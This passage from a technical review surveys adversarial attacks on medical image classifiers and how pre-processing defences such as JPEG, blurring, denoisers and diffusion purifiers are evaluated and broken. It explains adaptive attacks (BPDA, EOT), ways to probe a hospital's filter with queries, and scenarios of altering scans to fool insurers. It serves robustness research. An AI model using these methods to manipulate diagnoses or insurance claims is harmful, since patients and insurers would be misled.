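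Compressing the full-size photograph is safer for the diagnosis, but it also preserves more of the perturbation. To change one pixel of the downsized copy by 2 grey levels, an attacker can change a 10 by 10 square of the original by 2. This shifts the average-brightness coefficient of any JPEG block inside the square by 16. The standard step for that coefficient at quality 75 is 8, so the shift is two steps and survives in full. A setting that is safe for an archive can therefore be almost useless as a defence at the same resolution.

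## Attacks that take the pre-processing into account

Most results so far for filters and denoisers come from oblivious attacks, which ignore the pre-processing. Such a test shows only that the filter removes one particular perturbation. The filter and the model together form a new system with its own weaknesses, which an attacker can search for.

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a greyscale scan. The weights combine a fine checkerboard of plus and minus 0.001 with a broad pattern of plus 0.0005 on the left half and minus 0.0005 on the right. An attacker can change each pixel by up to 2 grey levels. An attacker who ignores the filter adds a matching checkerboard, which shifts the unfiltered score by about 100. A Gaussian blur erases the checkerboard and reduces the shift to almost zero. An attacker who knows about the blur brightens the left half by 2 and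 darkens the right half by 2. The blur hardly affects this change, so the score still shifts by about 50. The blur has therefore halved the shift an attacker can cause, but someone who tested only the first attack would conclude that it had removed almost all of it.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini say that security against oblivious attacks, which don't take the defence into account, "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as extremely weak, to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it.

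### Filters that hide the gradient

Gradient-based adaptive attacks need the gradient of the loss through the filter, but some filters have no useful gradient. Because JPEG rounds its coefficients, a very small change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero, and PGD does not move the pixels. Because of this problem, called gradient masking, an evaluator would measure the same accuracy with and without the attack, even though a slightly larger change might alter the diagnosis.

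*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can obscure the gradients that attacks use. Rounding and other steps without a usable derivative shatter the gradient, meaning that it is missing or incorrect. Random filters produce a different gradient on every run, so a single run can point the attack in the wrong direction. Long computations, such as the many steps of a purifier, can make the gradient shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

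They also list signs that an attack has failed to find a model's real weaknesses:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

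Several medical studies show such signs. MedRDF, the defence that votes on noisy copies, sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, and Ashraf and colleagues' undefended VGG-19 scored almost the same under tiny and very large budgets. These results may come from an attack that ignored the defence or an error in the experiment, rather than a masked gradient. Whatever the cause, they can't be used to judge how the system would perform against a competent attacker.

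Even an undefended model can show one of these signs. On Dong and colleagues' retinal photographs, Square Attack did more damage at 1/255 than PGD with full access to the model. Their 20-step PGD therefore missed some harmful perturbations, and its results may also somewhat overstate the robustness of other models.

### Attacking through a filter

Evaluators can get past a step with no useful gradient by approximating it. A good filter returns an image close to the one it received, so for the purpose of calculating the gradient, the attacker can pretend that it changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a filter $\psi$, it works as follows:

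1. The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the diagnostic model.
2. They calculate how each pixel of the filtered image affects the loss.
3. They apply that gradient directly to the unfiltered image and take a small step.
4. They repeat the process with the new image.

In symbols, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(\psi(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=\psi(x)} .$$

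Suppose a JPEG coefficient has a clean value of 10 and a quantisation step of 34, as at quality 75. Compression rounds it to 0, and the true gradient is zero. If a larger coefficient would raise the loss, the approximate gradient still points upwards. If each attack update adds 4, the coefficient goes from 10 to 14 and then to 18, which compression rounds up to 34, enlarging the attacker's change. The updates are less accurate than with a true gradient, so the attack often needs more of them. Keeping the real filter in step 1 is important because Athalye and colleagues found that replacing it there too made some attacks much weaker and others useless.

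For a random filter, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] .$$

Here $t$ is one random version of the filter. Averaging the gradient over ten draws reduces its random part to about a third, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to a tenth. The attacker does not need to predict which version the hospital will use, because the perturbation only has to work on most of them.

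An evaluator who averages too few draws from a randomised defence can mistake noise for robustness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that researchers typically used 10 to 30 draws, and argues that a fair test needs enough to represent the defence's average behaviour accurately.

### The re-evaluations of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access, but none had a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on gradients that were hard for attackers to use. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

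Guo and colleagues' input transformations were among the six. The attackers used EOT against random cropping and rescaling, BPDA against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and both against total-variation minimisation and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. The strongest of these defences had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. The new attack lowered accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and every time made the network give the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. The size of that budget is uncertain, because the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and the results table gives 0.005 (about 1.3).

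Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a code for its brightness band, much like the fuzzy transformation Tripathi and Mishra applied to COVID-19 scans. On CIFAR-10, its developers measured 50% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255 with ordinary training and 80% with adversarial training. Against BPDA, these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47% in the same study, so the encoding made the model less robust.

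PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9% under an attack that took this step into account. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness, which adds to the doubts about Rao and colleagues' apparent gain from combining a filter with adversarial training.

Defense-GAN resisted better, keeping 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, but Athalye and colleagues found misleading images that its generator could produce. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged because it already looks real, so this weakness matters for any GAN purifier. In their tests, the defence worked partly because its search for the nearest realistic image was imperfect.

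Athalye and Carlini next tested the representation-guided denoiser and pixel deflection. On ImageNet, attacks with a budget of 4/255 cut the accuracy of both to 0%. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier was enough to produce the attacker's chosen label every time. For pixel deflection they used BPDA and counted an attack as successful only if it produced the chosen label in at least nine of ten random runs, which it did for 97% of images.

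Defences similar to both have been used on medical images. Kansal and colleagues' COVID-19 denoiser has essentially the same design as the first, and pixel deflection is the first stage of Rao and colleagues' X-ray filter. The attacks do not depend on what an image shows, so the robustness reported in those two studies would probably not hold against them.

An attacker can even use a denoiser to harm the model it is meant to protect. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that images contained more unwanted noise after processing than before. It proposes training the denoiser on attacks against the full pipeline while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. Like the representation-guided loss, this requires gradients from the classifier.

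### Why random filters disappoint

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most random pre-processing defences had too little randomness to stop even standard PGD, so an attacker may not need EOT.

In a presentation of the work, Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. To preserve clean accuracy, a model must give the same diagnosis under every random version of the filter, which a developer can achieve by training it on randomly filtered images. However, a model that ignores the filter's random changes also responds more consistently to a perturbation, so the randomness no longer disrupts the attack. More randomness would disrupt it again but would also reduce clean accuracy further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence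 unless there is a principled reason for including it. Randomised smoothing meets this condition because its certificate follows from the distribution of the noise.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purifiers are harder to evaluate because the image passes through a large network dozens of times. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to store the intermediate results of every pass, which often takes more memory than a graphics processor has. In their tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues avoided storing these results by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

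*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaces the purifier, for the gradient calculation, with a shorter version that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the attacker can calculate the gradient directly. The attack uses 200 PGD steps and averages 20 random runs at each, for a total of 4,000 gradient calculations per image. The table shows how much the measured accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack, at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

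| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45 |
| PGD with averaging, adjoint gradient | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack, as Nie and colleagues measured it | 70.64 |
| AutoAttack, gradient through the shorter purifier | 63.60 |
| PGD with averaging, gradient through the shorter purifier | 46.84 |
| The attack in *ADBM* | 45.83 |

BPDA had defeated many earlier defences but was the weakest attack here. It assumes that the purifier changes nothing, which is a poor approximation when the purifier alters the image by many grey levels. A developer who tests a purifier only with BPDA can therefore greatly overestimate its robustness, even though the attack is adaptive.

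Other defences did worse. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which restores images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to zero. A third defence, SODEF, reached 49.28%, less than the 53.69% of the classifier it was meant to protect.

Attacks continued to improve. *DiffAttack* (2023) disrupts both the intermediate images produced during purification and the final diagnosis, and processes the purification steps in segments to save memory. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that gradient attacks work by steering the diffusion model itself. If they are right, an attacker could use the purifier's ability to draw realistic anatomy to produce a convincing scan that supports the wrong diagnosis.

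*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raises two further problems. Averaging gradients over all random runs can produce a poor compromise when different runs require different perturbations. The paper's attack avoids this and becomes effective within 10 to 30 steps. The paper also criticises testing each attacked image only once. If a perturbation fools a randomised defence in 20% of runs, a single test records 80% accuracy, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A clinic could make repeated attempts like this if it can resubmit rejected insurance claims.

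*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites as an existing finding that researchers had overestimated the gains from diffusion purification. Even so, 46% is far better than the 0% for JPEG and the representation-guided denoiser, although those results come from different images and budgets. The 46% is also close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at about the same budget. The medical results are little guide to how diffusion purification would perform against the attacks in the table, because the attacks in those studies appear not to have taken the purifier into account.

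### Recent claims of high robustness

Papers on newer purifiers still report large gains, but the attacks in such tests can be fragile. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, converting AutoAttack's images to whole-number pixel values, as saving an image file usually does, brought accuracy back to about 38% before any filter had run, because the attack relied on fractions of a grey level. Evaluators should round the attacked images before measuring a defence, so that they don't credit it with accuracy that rounding alone restores.

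In *ShapePuri*, Li and Kainz (2026) report 84.06% clean accuracy and 81.64% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and describe their method as the first defence to exceed 80%. The method trains a classifier on clean and attacked images, including versions that emphasise the object's outline and versions with randomly altered textures. Despite the method's name, the trained classifier runs alone, without purifying images first. The result therefore provides no evidence for filtering, and a full-pipeline attack would only have to target the classifier.

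It is unclear whether Li and Kainz's attack took the pre-processing into account. They write that the attacking and trained models are the same, but elsewhere say only that the two share an architecture. If they computed the perturbations on an ordinary network with the same architecture, the 81.64% measures resistance to a transfer attack.

Their other results give reasons for caution:

- AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of ShapePuri by 2.4 percentage points. An adversarially trained network of the same type lost 18 points in their comparison, from 77.96% to 59.64%.
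- They list 73.02% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier. Nie and colleagues measured 40.93% for the same combination and budget when they attacked through the purifier, so the listed figure probably comes from a weaker attack.
- ShapePuri's lead also depends on a larger network. With ResNet-50 it reached 73.68%, slightly below the 74.19% of OSCP, a rival purifier that used the same classifier.

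An independent researcher could settle the matter by running AutoAttack directly on ShapePuri's final weights. This should require no special technique, because there is no filter to account for.

### Attackers who do not know the pipeline

Defenders often reply that a real attacker would not have this much information. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) call access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic, and report that conclusions about robustness can change when the attacker knows less. A test with full access measures the worst case, which may be much worse than what a hospital would face.

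*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) takes the idea furthest by hiding the filter's design behind a secret key and refusing queries from anyone without it. The paper describes approximating the filter as close to impossible, but this depends on the outputs staying secret too. An insurer reveals an output each time it approves or rejects a claim, and a clinic that uses the software routinely sees its diagnoses.

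An attacker can quickly identify a common filter by querying the model. One who suspects that a hospital compresses images at quality 75 can submit the same image twice, first as it is and then compressed at that quality. If the hospital does compress at 75, the second compression changes very little and the two scores will be almost equal; otherwise they will probably differ. Two queries are enough to test one candidate, and few candidates are plausible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the same point about malware detectors, whose pre-processing attackers can approximate because only a small range of steps is common.

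An attacker who cannot send queries can design one perturbation for several possible defences by averaging the gradient over them, just as they would for a random defence. They might include, for example, JPEG compression at three qualities, a blur and a median filter. The perturbation will be weaker against each defence than one designed for that defence alone, but it may still work against all of them.

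The malware paper proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before it reaches the model, which makes the pre-processing much harder for an attacker to guess. An encrypted scan would be effectively noise to an existing diagnostic model, so the hospital would have to train a new one.

An attacker who knows the filter also needs fewer queries. If the software shrinks a photograph to a tenth of its width, the attacker can change whole 10 by 10 squares instead of single pixels. The search is then as efficient as a direct attack on the model.

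Random filters slow this search down, which Gao counts as a remaining benefit. A query attacker makes a small change and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. Suppose the change shifts the score by 0.01, while the random filter makes it vary by 0.05 from one query to the next. The attacker then needs about 200 queries for each version of the image, instead of one, to detect the shift reliably. A limit on the number of queries per user would make this much harder.

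*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that a defender can get a similar effect by altering the reported scores after diagnosis instead of filtering the image before it. This leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a hospital worried mainly about query attacks avoids the loss of accuracy on unattacked images that pre-processing may cause. Altering the scores gives no protection against a perturbation computed on another model.

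Keeping the filter secret therefore has some value, but measuring how much requires an experiment. A developer could give one team the model without the filter, allow it a fixed number of queries, and report accuracy under the team's attacks alongside accuracy under attacks with full access. An oblivious test does not measure the value of secrecy, because its attacker never tries to discover the filter.

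### Adaptive tests on medical images

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, published from 2018 onwards. Only two considered strong defences, and five others used defences that were weak or that attackers had already broken. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them for very few steps with small budgets. Each paper used only one X-ray dataset, and nine studied only one type of network.

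They also argue that ordinary robust accuracy is a poor measure for chest X-rays, because one X-ray can show several diseases and radiologists may disagree about which. They propose counting how many of a patient's top $k$ findings remain among the model's top $k$ after an attack. They would also weight errors by their consequences, because confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments.

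Few of the medical studies discussed so far tested their defence against an attack on the whole pipeline. The table shows which parts of the pipeline each study attacked, as far as the published descriptions make this clear.

| Defence | Result under attack | What the attack targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and Mishra, rounding | 95.31% accuracy | Apparently a classifier alone |
| Rao and colleagues, two-stage filter | 0.688 AUC | Classifier alone |
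| Kansal and colleagues, trained denoiser | 82% accuracy | Classifier alone |
| Xu and colleagues, voting on noisy copies | 90.2% accuracy | Apparently the classifier alone |
| Ankile and colleagues, diffusion | 75% accuracy | Apparently the classifier alone |
| Karami and colleagues, selective diffusion | 87.33% accuracy | Classifier alone |
| Wang and colleagues, low-pass filter | Accuracy fell again | Filter and classifier |
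| Yao and colleagues, compression and detector | 98.7–100% detection AUC | Compression, classifier and detector |

Laousy and colleagues' certified segmentation needs no such test, since the certificate holds for any attack within its small radius.

Yao, He and Zhou (2021) designed *Medical Aegis*, the last row of the table, to resist attackers who know the defence, and they describe it as the first to withstand such attackers on medical images. It compresses every image with JPEG at quality 80. A trained detector then accepts or rejects the image based on the diagnostic model's internal values.

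A stress test explains the design. Attackers with a budget of 4/256 tried to raise the model's internal values as high as possible on retinal photographs. The average value rose by 481% near the output but by only 7% in the first block of layers. An attacker can therefore change the late layers' values almost at will but has much less control over the early ones, where traces of the attack remain. Compression weakened this control even though the attackers used BPDA to account for it. At quality 70, the rise near the output was 54% instead of 481%.

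Yao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each diagnosis, using values from early and late layers. During training, an attacker repeatedly altered images to fool the current detector. The tests covered 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays, and used two diagnostic networks. The adaptive attacks took 100 steps with a budget of 16/256. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew every weight and tried to change the diagnosis and evade the detector at the same time, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression step.

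Against this attack, the detector had an AUC of 90 to 93% without compression and 98.7 to 100% with it. Compression alone would not have stopped the attack, but it limited the attacker's effect on the detector. On unattacked retinal photographs, compression lowered the diagnostic model's score only slightly, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Discarding the last four bits of each pixel value worked equally well for detection but lowered that score to 96.8%.

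These percentages measure how well the detector separates attacked images from clean ones, not diagnostic accuracy. Yao and colleagues also report detection rates at a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images, which would leave a hospital with 100 rejected scans per 1,000 even without attacks. The near-perfect AUC suggests that a threshold rejecting fewer clean images would also work on their test set, but images from another scanner might not separate as cleanly.

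Yao and colleagues' adaptive attacks may not have been the strongest possible. The lowest score with compression, 92.3%, came from a conventional attack that did not target the detector. That attack limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, so the results are not directly comparable, but a real attacker can choose either kind. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the drop and suggest that the detector may have overfitted to the attacks it was trained on. Their results are the best evidence in the table for an adaptively tested defence, but they attacked their own design. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences whose designers had also claimed that they withstood adaptive attacks.

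### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training avoids much of this difficulty because it adds no separate step for an attacker to work around. Standard PGD acts on the whole system, and developers use such attacks during training. Adversarial training was the only defence that Athalye and colleagues singled out as passing their checks for masked gradients, and they could not disprove its developers' claims.

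Dong and colleagues measured what it costs on the Messidor photographs, in the task with two classes:

| Training | No attack | PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial | 58.8% | 55.8% |

Out of 240 test images, the adversarially trained model classified 30 fewer correctly without an attack and 113 more correctly under attack. If errors on clean and attacked images matter equally, adversarial training gives more correct diagnoses overall only when attackers have altered more than about 21% of the images. Few hospitals would expect that many altered images, though an insurer that examines only suspicious claims might.

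The small gap between 58.8% and 55.8% can also be misleading, because part of the apparent stability may come from a model that has learned less about the disease. Guessing would get about half of the images right, and a model that ignored the image would score the same with and without an attack. Rao and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost almost no performance on unattacked X-rays from CheXpert, a far larger collection, so the 960 training images in the Messidor experiment may have been too few.

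## Perturbations that do not resemble fine noise

The usual case for blurring or compressing an image before diagnosis is a short argument:

1. An adversarial perturbation is fine, high-frequency noise.
2. The diagnosis does not depend on detail that fine.
3. Removing the fine detail therefore removes the attack and spares the diagnosis.

The conclusion holds only where both premises are true. Many perturbations consist largely of fine noise, and many diseases are visible in a slightly blurred image, but both have important exceptions.

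### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern of light and dark repeats over a given distance. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next repeat every two pixels, so their frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, the highest a row of pixels can hold. A gradual change from bright on the left to dark on the right has a frequency close to zero. The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves and gives the magnitude (strength) and phase (position of the peaks) of each.

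A low-pass filter keeps low-frequency waves and weakens or removes high-frequency ones. A Gaussian blur of strength $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of a wave with frequency $f$ by

$$\exp\left(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2\right).$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel preserves 58% of the contrast of a wave that repeats every six pixels, whether the wave comes from an attacker's perturbation or the patient's tissue.

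### The frequencies of a perturbation

Perturbations against an ordinary network contain a lot of fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) took the Fourier transforms of PGD perturbations computed for everyday photographs. The perturbations had similar strength at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their contrast at low ones. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network, however, were mostly low-frequency.

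Yin and colleagues also added single waves to photographs, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who expects a blur can still use many frequencies that the blur does not remove. Yin and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect JPEG, or any other method that removes high frequencies, to withstand a worst-case perturbation.

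Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the belief in high-frequency perturbations came mostly from experiments on CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Blurring and JPEG had some early success, and researchers took this as confirmation that perturbations were high-frequency. To test the belief directly, Maiya and colleagues adapted PGD so that each step changes the image only at chosen frequencies:

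$$\delta_f = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(\nabla_x L)\big)\Big).$$

$D$ is the cosine transform that JPEG uses, and the mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen frequencies and 0 for the rest. The attacker transforms the gradient, removes the unwanted frequencies and transforms it back. Taking the sign of the result reintroduces some high-frequency content, so the restriction is approximate.

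On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and adversarially trained networks to low-frequency ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet, even ordinary networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations were invisible in these larger photographs, contrary to an earlier claim that they would make an attack noticeable.

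The type of network matters too. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 and passed the attacked images through low-pass filters with different cutoffs. Very low cutoffs blurred the images too much for convolutional networks to classify. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on CIFAR-10 climbed to about 40%, then fell to zero as more of the perturbation passed through. Even the best cutoff left most images misclassified, although the attack was computed without taking the filter into account.

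Vision transformers did worse under strong filtering. When only low frequencies remained, their accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. This may not hold for microscope slides, because the low-pass filter that Wang and colleagues tested largely restored the accuracy of pathology foundation models, many of which are transformers.

The findings are not fully consistent. Maiya and colleagues attribute the frequencies of perturbations to the dataset and report similar behaviour across architectures. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, used only ImageNet but found mainly high-frequency perturbations for ResNet-50 and middle-to-low ones for two transformers. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict, because Maiya and colleagues examined the networks' gradients, whereas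 Amerehi and Healy examined finished perturbations from another attack. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) also describes the earlier results as contradictory, and cites evidence that attacks on low and high frequencies together do more damage.

Evidence from medical images is sparse. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) examined perturbations of chest X-rays with a budget of 0.021, or about 5/255. When amplified ten times, the perturbations appeared as structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions. The paper says this pattern explains why the diagnoses failed, but it relies on visual inspection.

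*Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) replaced noise with a bias field, a smooth variation in brightness that poor image acquisition often leaves on a chest X-ray. The attack adjusts this variation locally to mislead the classifier while keeping it smooth enough to look natural. A mild blur would barely change such a broad pattern, and a radiologist who noticed it could mistake it for an ordinary imaging fault.

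### Purifying attacks on waves

Diffusion purification doesn't depend on the perturbation being high-frequency, because the noise it adds covers all frequencies. Amerehi and Healy tested it against attacks that alter an image's waves as well as its pixels. Their attacked image is

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big((M \otimes \delta_{\text{mag}})\, e^{i(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\Big) + \delta_{\text{pixel}} .$$

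Here $M$ and $\phi$ are the magnitudes and phases of the image's waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The attacker can strengthen or weaken waves through $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, shift them through $\delta_{\text{phase}}$, and change pixels directly through $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$. The attack penalises the overall difference from the original image instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

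The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet with $t^* = 0.15$, averaged over five versions of the attack: pixels, magnitudes, phases, magnitudes with phases, and all three together.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.69 | 7.52 | 70.08 | 65.58 |
| ViT-B | 80.47 | 0.90 | 75.96 | 74.74 |
| Swin-B | 84.57 | 0.01 | 78.83 | 77.34 |

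Purification worked at least as well for the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, as for ResNet-50, even though the perturbations used against the transformers were lower in frequency. It lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. The attack formula contains only the classifier, so these attacks appear to have been computed without taking the purifier into account.

A perturbation spread over a large area could survive purification. For example, an attacker could brighten the left half of a 224 by 224 scan by 2 grey levels and darken the right half by 2. With MedFedPure's noise schedule, $t^* = 0.15$ adds noise of about 59 grey levels at each pixel, but averaging over the 25,088 pixels in one half reduces the noise to about 0.4 grey levels. The perturbation shrinks only from 2 to 1.8, so it remains clear in the noisy image. A scan slightly brighter on one side also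 looks realistic, so the purifier would probably leave the difference in place.

### Signs of disease in the fine detail

Some evidence suggests that fine detail is dispensable in everyday photographs. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with part of the frequency range removed. Removing most of the highest quarter made little or no difference on ImageNet, whereas removing 90% of the lowest quarter cut accuracy by about 35%. Yin and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with a stronger filter. Training and testing an ImageNet network on low-pass filtered images lowered its accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8% on clean images and from 44.5% to 34.7% on images with altered contrast. The network relied more on broad patterns, which contrast changes disturb. Differences in contrast between scanners could lower accuracy on medical images in a similar way.

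Microcalcifications are hard for any filter to preserve. *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making* reports that 30 to 50% of breast cancers show them on mammography, and that they measure between 0.1 and 1 mm. If each pixel covers 0.07 mm, a round speck 0.5 mm across keeps almost all the contrast at its centre after a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel. A speck of 0.2 mm keeps about 64% and one of 0.1 mm about 23%. The blur therefore does the most harm to the smallest specks, and according to *Breast Microcalcification Diagnosis Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network from Digital Mammograms*, microcalcifications associated with malignant lesions tend to be smaller.

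*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) measured how low-pass filtering affects breast cancer diagnosis. The study used 720 mammography examinations at nine filter settings, from no filtering to severe. Ten radiologists each read every examination once, at a randomly chosen setting. Five neural networks read every examination at every setting. The table shows how filtering affected the ability to separate malignant from non-malignant cases.

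| Lesion | Radiologists | Networks trained on unfiltered images | Networks trained on filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Worse | Worse | Still worse |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost unchanged | Worse | Almost unchanged |

For microcalcifications, retraining did not significantly reduce the harm, which suggests that the filter had destroyed information. For soft tissue lesions, the information was still there, but networks trained on unfiltered images had learned to use fine detail that radiologists ignore. A purchased model that the hospital cannot retrain could therefore get worse at finding both kinds of lesion, even if radiologists confirmed that masses were still easy to see.

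The 2020 preprint by Makino and colleagues suggests that the networks relied on the borders of soft tissue lesions, while radiologists used the bright areas inside. The networks also used detail outside the regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious. Filtering only the area outside these regions reduced performance on soft tissue lesions about as much as filtering the whole image. A defence that left suspicious regions untouched might therefore still reduce the model's performance.

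According to the preprint, only 62 breasts had a malignant lesion, 26 of them with microcalcifications. Four had an architectural distortion, in which thin straight lines radiate through the tissue. Filtering makes these lines hard to see, but Makino and colleagues grouped distortions with masses and other soft tissue lesions. Four cases are too few to show whether radiologists missed distortions more often.

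Thin fracture lines raise a similar problem, and its severity depends on the type of filter. A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ leaves a straight line one pixel wide with 40% of its contrast, compared with 16% for a single-pixel speck, because it averages each pixel on the line with neighbours that are also on the line. A 3 by 3 median filter erases the same line completely, because only three of the nine pixels in each window belong to the line and the median therefore comes from the surrounding bone.

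In a cell nucleus, a clump of chromatin may be only two or three pixels wide. If the gaps between clumps are equally wide, the texture repeats every four to six pixels, and a blur with $\sigma = 1$ leaves 29 to 58% of its contrast. A perturbation with the same spacing would keep the same share, so no blur strength could remove the perturbation and preserve the texture.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes evidence that adversarial training makes models rely more on low frequencies. This lowers accuracy on classes that require fine detail and can leave the models more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

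### X-rays altered through a text prompt

In August 2026, a study moved further from the idea of added noise. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, altered X-rays with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The attack works as follows:

1. The software encodes the X-ray $x$ as a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$, and adds noise to get $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$.
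2. Stable Diffusion estimates the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology". The word *t* is a placeholder with no fixed meaning.
3. The software subtracts the estimated noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ and decodes the result into an image:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{Dec}\left(\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}(z_t, t, e)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right).$$

4. The classifier diagnoses the new image. The attacker then adjusts the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers $e$, to push the diagnosis further from the truth.

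Stable Diffusion and the classifier stay fixed, and the attack does not limit how much each pixel can change. To keep the image close to the original, Pal and colleagues choose, from the versions that fool the classifier, the one with the smallest squared difference from the original. In the multi-disease task they also penalise visible differences.

They attacked three classifiers on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and recognising 15 diseases at once. For comparison they used FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small overall change. The table gives the AUC.

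| Task and classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.7931 | 0.4986 | 0.4531 | 0.4496 | 0.3885 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.7561 | 0.7327 | 0.7451 | 0.6894 | 0.5646 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.6777 | 0.6494 | 0.6625 | 0.5337 | 0.4032 |
| 15 diseases, DenseNet | 0.8319 | 0.5230 | 0.5641 | 0.5373 | 0.4878 |
| 15 diseases, ResNet | 0.7810 | 0.5164 | 0.5027 | 0.5380 | 0.4531 |
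| 15 diseases, EfficientNet | 0.7989 | 0.5232 | 0.4959 | 0.5080 | 0.4441 |

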